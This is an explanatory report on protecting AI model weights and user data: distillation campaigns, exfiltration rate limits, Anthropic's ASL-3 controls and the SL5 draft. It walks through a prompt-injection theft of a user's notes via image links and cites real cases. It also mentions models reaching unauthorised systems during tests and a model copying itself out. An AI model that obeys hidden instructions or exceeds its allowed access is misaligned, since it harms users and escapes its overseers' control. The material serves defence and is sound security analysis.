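| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
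| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and training data, and attempting prompt injection against Claude Code |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

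The companies allegedly used fake accounts, cloud resellers and a grey market of relay services, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to extract reasoning that the provider hides. Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the accusations.

Distillation traffic is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A billion tokens of text takes up about four gigabytes, so a data cap designed to stop the theft of two terabytes of weights would not catch it.

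### How much does distillation explain?

The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models are a very good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but that losing them would not slow Chinese companies much.

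Outsiders cannot settle this, because the companies do not disclose everything they train on. Some experiments suggest both sides are partly right. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the correct ones. Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. A rival would then gain an advantage from the stolen answers but still have to do expensive training of its own. The combined training used models of at most three billion parameters, so the balance could differ for large ones.

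The same experiments cast doubt on a common defence, which is to show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Withholding reasoning can hinder distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a student's score on a mathematics test fell from 68.4 to 31.4 per cent after it was trained on answers without their reasoning steps. But Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand the summaries back into full reasoning, which did not have to match the original. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded versions improved about as much as students trained on the original reasoning.

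They also tested a defence that alters the stronger model's answers to make them worse for training. It seemed to work right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the student had almost caught up, even when the alterations had cut the stronger model's own score by 30 per cent. The US agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, as well as to detect suspicious accounts and share information with each other, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The Next Web objects that customers a company wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it.

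Detection is probably the better investment. But in testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) described AI companies' record on misuse as mixed, partly because stricter checks also inconvenience legitimate customers.

### When the model discloses a user's notes

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question, saved memory and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably separate instructions from information. A theft might go like this:

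1. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions.
2. The user asks an AI assistant to summarise new messages. The service puts the email and the user's saved notes into the same prompt.
3. The model follows the hidden instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains text from the notes.
4. The user's app tries to display the image, which sends the address, and the notes in it, to the attacker's server.

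In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that did not require the user to click on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said it had not affected any customers. In 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's saved memory. From then on, the Mac app sent a copy of each new conversation to Rehberger's server, until OpenAI fixed the app.

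The operating system detects nothing unusual, because the inference program only reads a prompt and writes an answer, as the policy allows. The software is the reviewed version, so its measurements are correct. Confidential computing doesn't prevent the theft either, because the answer containing the notes goes to a user who was entitled to receive it.

The attacker gets only what is in the prompt or what the model can look up, typically a few kilobytes of one user's data. In an ordinary chat service, the weights are safe from this attack because the model calculates with them but cannot read them as text. But a model that can run commands on a server could copy any file its tools are permitted to open, including the weights if permissions allow. An SELinux policy helps by blocking those tools from the weights and other users' notes.

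Services can reduce the risk by refusing to load images and links from unknown addresses, fetching only the notes a question requires, and asking the user before the assistant sends anything out. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions also helps, but attackers can keep trying new wording.

### Which defences affect which thefts?

In this table, "verified builds" means reproducible builds whose measurements a remote party checks by attestation.

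| Route | What a thief can get | Access control | Verified builds | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee or stolen login with read access | Everything the account may read | Partly, by narrowing what each account may read | No effect | Fewer people with access; interfaces that prevent copying |
| Person who can approve releases or change the policy | Potentially all weights, prompts and saved memory | Partly, by limiting who can change a running server | Partly, by leaving evidence in the source code and log | A second approver |
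| Processor side channel | Keys and prompts; weights only very slowly | Partly, by restricting what an attacker can run | Partly, by confirming that fixes are on | Separate machines for separate customers |
| Electromagnetic leakage | Possibly keys | No effect | No effect | Guards and shielding |
| Traffic analysis | A conversation's topic, sometimes its text | No effect | No effect | Padding; sending several tokens at a time |
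| Query-based extraction | So far, the model's width and final layer | No effect | No effect | Limits on probabilities and score adjustments |
| Distillation | An imitation of some of the model's abilities | No effect | No effect | Detecting suspicious accounts |
| Prompt injection | One user's prompt and saved notes | Only if the model can use tools on the server | No effect | Blocking unknown links; asking the user first |

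## What do AI companies and security standards add in case these measures fail?

A thief who gets past the access policy and the boot checks still has to move the weights out of the data centre. AI companies therefore add defences that can work even after an attacker has taken over a server. The main ones are limits on outgoing data (egress limits) and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

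### How an egress limit slows a theft

The time a theft takes is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit per second, sending them takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

At 1 megabit per second, copying out 1 terabyte of model weights takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A 40-kilobyte prompt is only 320,000 bits, so it takes about a third of a second at the same rate. The connection could carry 270,000 such prompts in a day, so limiting bandwidth does almost nothing to protect them.

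The delay gives the security team time to notice the theft. If the team has a 5 per cent chance of detecting it on any given day, the probability that it goes unnoticed for *d* days is 0.95 to the power *d*.

Thieves can shorten the theft in two ways. They can compress the weights, for instance by rounding each one from eight bits to four, which usually makes the model only slightly worse. They can also send different parts through several exits at once, if each exit has its own limit. If *c* is the compression factor, *n* the number of exits and *r* the limit on each, the time is

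*t* = 8 × 10¹² ÷ (*c* × *n* × *r*).

| Limit on each exit | Exits | Bits per parameter | Time to send the weights | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1 | 8 | 2.2 hours | Over 99% |
| 1 megabit per second | 1 | 8 | 93 days | 1% |
| 1 megabit per second | 1 | 4 | 46 days | 9% |
| 1 megabit per second | 10 | 8 | 9.3 days | 62% |
| 1 megabit per second | 10 | 4 | 4.6 days | 79% |

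The 5 per cent daily chance of detection is an assumption, and a thief could lower it by copying more slowly. Someone who used a tenth of the limit on a single exit would need 926 days to copy the uncompressed weights. If the smaller flow cut the daily chance of detection to 0.1 per cent, the thief would have about a 40 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 1 per cent at full speed. A low limit therefore still needs good monitoring.

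An operator can also choose the longest intrusion it wants to withstand and calculate the bandwidth limit from that. To keep a thief from sending out a four-bit copy of the model through ten exits within a year, it would have to limit each exit to about 12.7 kilobits per second, which is slower than a 1990s telephone modem.

### How low can the limit go?

A limit on outgoing data must also leave room for the model's answers. At about four bytes per token, a user who receives 50 tokens a second needs 1,600 bits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would serve at most 625 such users at once. Answers for 100,000 users would need 160 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could send out the trillion-parameter model in about 14 hours. Using only 1 per cent, which might pass for normal variation in traffic, would take 58 days.

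Egress limits therefore work much better for a model used by a few hundred employees than for a popular public service. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues explicitly makes the same assumption, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and says a company needs other controls if they are not. It suggests reducing the outputs, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarising results before they leave.

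A limit also works only if it covers every way out, and companies can be wrong about which ways out exist. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but a similar overlooked connection would let a thief bypass the limit. A thief could also bypass it by copying weights to a portable drive, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

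### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has published more about its weight security than most AI companies. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, including these:

- **Egress limits** on the computing environments that hold weights. Anthropic called them preliminary and did not publish the rate. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed became very difficult.
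- **Two-person authorisation.** An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.
- **Permitted-program lists** on company devices, which block any program that Anthropic has not approved.
- **Stricter code changes.** Developers must sign their changes to important code, and some changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps to review routine ones.

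Anthropic described the egress limits as the most experimental of these measures and the others as established practice. It said that introducing the limits had already forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. It also saw the limits as preparation in case it might have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

A rough calculation shows what a second approver can add. In the earlier example of 20 people with access, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being compromised, the yearly risk of a theft was about 2 per cent. If a theft needs two of them, there are 190 possible pairs, and the risk falls to about

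190 × 0.001² = 0.00019, or one in 5,000.

This assumes that approvers refuse every fraudulent request. If they approved nine in ten, the risk would be about 1.8 per cent, hardly lower than with no second approver. The rule also applies only to people who ask for access. An attacker who hijacks a running inference server does not have to ask, because the server already has the weights in memory.

The permitted-program lists have a similar gap, because they do not confine a hijacked program on a server. They resemble the Linux kernel's file appraisal, but Anthropic describes them as a control on employees' devices that stops "less sophisticated malware". They make it harder to steal an engineer's login from a laptop.

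### What companies have reported since

In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls for weights. Besides those from 2025, they included a rule that staff with special cloud privileges must log in again every hour, and technical blocks on saving weights to storage outside the company's control. Another control rejects sensitive requests from unapproved network locations, so a stolen login should be useless on the thief's own computer. Anthropic said the egress limits made a theft "more time-consuming and detectable", but did not give a rate for them.

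The company had also stopped defining ASL-3 by a list of required controls, which it had found too rigid. It kept the general aim of being highly protected against most attackers. This lets engineers replace a weak control with a better one, but leaves outsiders with less to check.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, counts the same ten controls. Anthropic had removed the caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits are among them. The company gave three reasons why protecting weights was getting harder. It was using more data centres, and some of their operators had less mature security than others. AI was improving attackers' abilities faster than defences were improving. And as companies blocked distillation and checked customers more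 strictly, stealing the weights became relatively more attractive.

The August report also disclosed a break-in that the weight controls could not have stopped, because using the models did not require access to the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and according to ai.rud.is nobody reached any weights.

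Other companies have described comparable measures in less detail. OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to stored research weights, and that its research network allowed outgoing connections only to listed destinations. A thief who can use one of those destinations gets around this restriction, but a bandwidth limit would still restrict how much data they could take. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security comparable to particular RAND levels, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research.

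### The dispute over data centre partners

Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ASL-3 standard covers theft by "corporate espionage teams", and it requires these partners to have controls equivalent to Anthropic's own. In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, a critic argued publicly that the company was breaking its own standard:

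1. The standard promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Anthropic's partners.
2. The weights are on servers in many of the partners' ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these partners ordered a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights. Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference recommends protections against this that most data centres do not have.

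The critic saw only about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting in the following year, but complained that Anthropic had promised something it could not deliver.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but that the details of partnerships were confidential. A second Anthropic employee said the standard did not cover the scenario because it excludes "sophisticated insiders", which on this reading can include the partners' staff. The company had added that exclusion shortly before it activated ASL-3.

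The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The standard defines sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The Anthropic employee had thought this meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The employee could not explain why the text was broader and offered to push for clearer wording. Under the narrower meaning, a data centre manager without authorised access to the weights would not be excluded, so the critic's objection would stand.

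Another reply defended the cloud companies' technology. Amazon's Nitro servers have no administrator account that can read customers' data, and NCC Group, which also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, found no gaps in the Nitro design. This is good evidence that the design would stop an ordinary employee acting alone, but weaker evidence that it would stop a team that can open the server and attach equipment to it, as WireTap and TEE.fail did with other hardware.

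The critic had the better argument about the wording, though nobody outside these companies can tell whether the partners' defences would have worked. Requiring equivalent controls from a partner does not solve the problem, because the partner's own executives run those controls. The February 2026 report did not settle the matter. It still lists corporate espionage among the threats ASL-3 addresses and still excludes insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights, but it does not specify whose staff count as insiders.

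Anthropic's newer policy sets a higher goal for the industry. It recommends RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### The SL5 draft's weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company could earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet. The draft would put all work on that model inside a network with no outside connections. Within that network, separate areas called weight enclaves would hold the weights and the machines that use them. (These are whole sections of a data centre, unlike the enclaves inside a processor.)

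A weight enclave would have these restrictions:

- **Hardware-enforced rate caps.** A physical device limits all outgoing data. The cap should hold even if attackers control every computer inside and nobody has noticed them.
- **Signed code only.** Machines refuse any program that has not passed testing and received a signature. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave. Experiments designed by AI models run elsewhere in the network, in confined machines without access to the weights.
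- **A single site.** Each enclave must be in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff move anything too large for the rate cap on encrypted disks.
- **Two people.** Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one of them from a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure area.

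The draft would also require shielded racks, partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and the rate cap would slow that model as much as it would slow a human thief.

The single-site rule creates a problem for training. Developers increasingly want to spread a training run over several data centres, because one site may not have enough electricity. After each step, the sites have to combine their gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight. There is one gradient per weight, so for a trillion-parameter model at two bytes each, one exchange is

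10¹² × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

At 1 megabit per second, sending 2 terabytes of gradients between sites once would take about 185 days. If a training step took 10 seconds, exchanging gradients after every step would require a connection of 1.6 terabits per second. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, but a link fast enough for normal distributed training could also copy the weights out in seconds, so a rate cap cannot allow this training and still keep theft slow.

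Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative example in which sites exchange gradients once a day on encrypted disks. Two terabytes is easy to carry, but with 10-second steps each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the sites' copies of the model could diverge. The example is for reinforcement learning, which may need fewer exchanges than other training because the model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task. Thieves could also steal the disks, though they would need the encryption key to read them.

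The draft leaves open whether a long-distance connection could be safe enough to replace the disks. For less sensitive links between buildings, it requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several such devices would stop a state attacker, and have asked for evidence on that and for other ways to train models across sites.

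### Do the standards require access control and reproducible builds?

The main public standards for weight security do not single out either technique, although several of their requirements serve the same purposes.

| Document | Mandatory access control | Reproducible builds | Closest measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 report | Not among its main recommendations | Not among its main recommendations | Interfaces that let staff use weights without copying them; confidential computing |
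| SL5 draft, version 0.1 | Not in its access-control requirements | Not in its acquisition or supply-chain requirements | Only tested and signed programs may run near the weights |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Apparently not named | Apparently not named | Limits on which people and programs can reach the weights |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 report | Not among the measures it describes | Not among the measures it describes | Signed builds; permitted-program lists on employees' devices |

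RAND recommends copy-resistant interfaces, which an SELinux policy could enforce by letting only the interface program open the weight files. A company could also put the weights on a separate machine.

The SL5 draft adapts a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, but its access-control section does not select the catalogue's entry for mandatory access control. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom chips. A company can write an SELinux policy much faster than that, so the omission does not mean that Thiergart and colleagues consider mandatory access control unnecessary. They plan to add most controls from existing government standards later.

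The draft's rule on signed code is stricter than an ordinary signature check, because someone must test each program first. But the tests may miss a change that attackers make during the build, as they did in the SolarWinds attack. Independent rebuilds would close much of that gap, and companies could start on them now.

Companies can choose to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the AI Act. Under its security chapter, signatories are expected to decide which attackers they need to stop, including outsiders and insiders, and to choose suitable protections. They may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. A signatory could therefore use mandatory access control or reproducible builds to help it comply, or use neither.

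Anthropic's build process follows SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software on its way from source code to release. Reproducible builds are one way to meet SLSA's requirements, but they are not mandatory. A company can instead comply with a signed record from a protected build server, and its customers then have to trust that server.

### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

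Some sceptics think SL5 is unattainable. In one online debate, a supporter defined the goal as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that one of China's highest-priority hacking operations would fail to steal the weights within two years. A sceptic who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could expect to protect a file in use against such an effort for that long. The computer has to decrypt the file, and a state can attack the computer or bribe or threaten the people who maintain it. The sceptic added that RAND's list of attacks omits many standard spying techniques.

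The goal is certainly demanding. An 85 per cent chance of success over two years allows a constant risk of only about 0.7 per cent a month. If three states each made an independent attempt and each had a 15 per cent chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent.

The sceptic also doubted that companies would adopt the necessary measures. In the sceptic's experience, organisations that asked for very high security rejected the strict isolation this required, then installed something weaker and treated it as equivalent. Even perfect enforcement would not help if the policy was wrong.

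Supporters of SL5 reply that they are not promising certainty, and Thiergart and colleagues describe it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. Even if attackers take over every machine in an enclave and can read the weights, the rate cap limits what they can send over the network, and the rule that two people must be present makes it harder to carry a disk out. A state would have to defeat the network, physical and personnel defences together, which should take longer and give the company more chances to notice.

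The evidence so far mostly supports the sceptic's view of adoption. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft does not commit their employers to anything. Its organisers hope that, from 2028 or 2029, companies that begin the slow preparations now will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown flaws.
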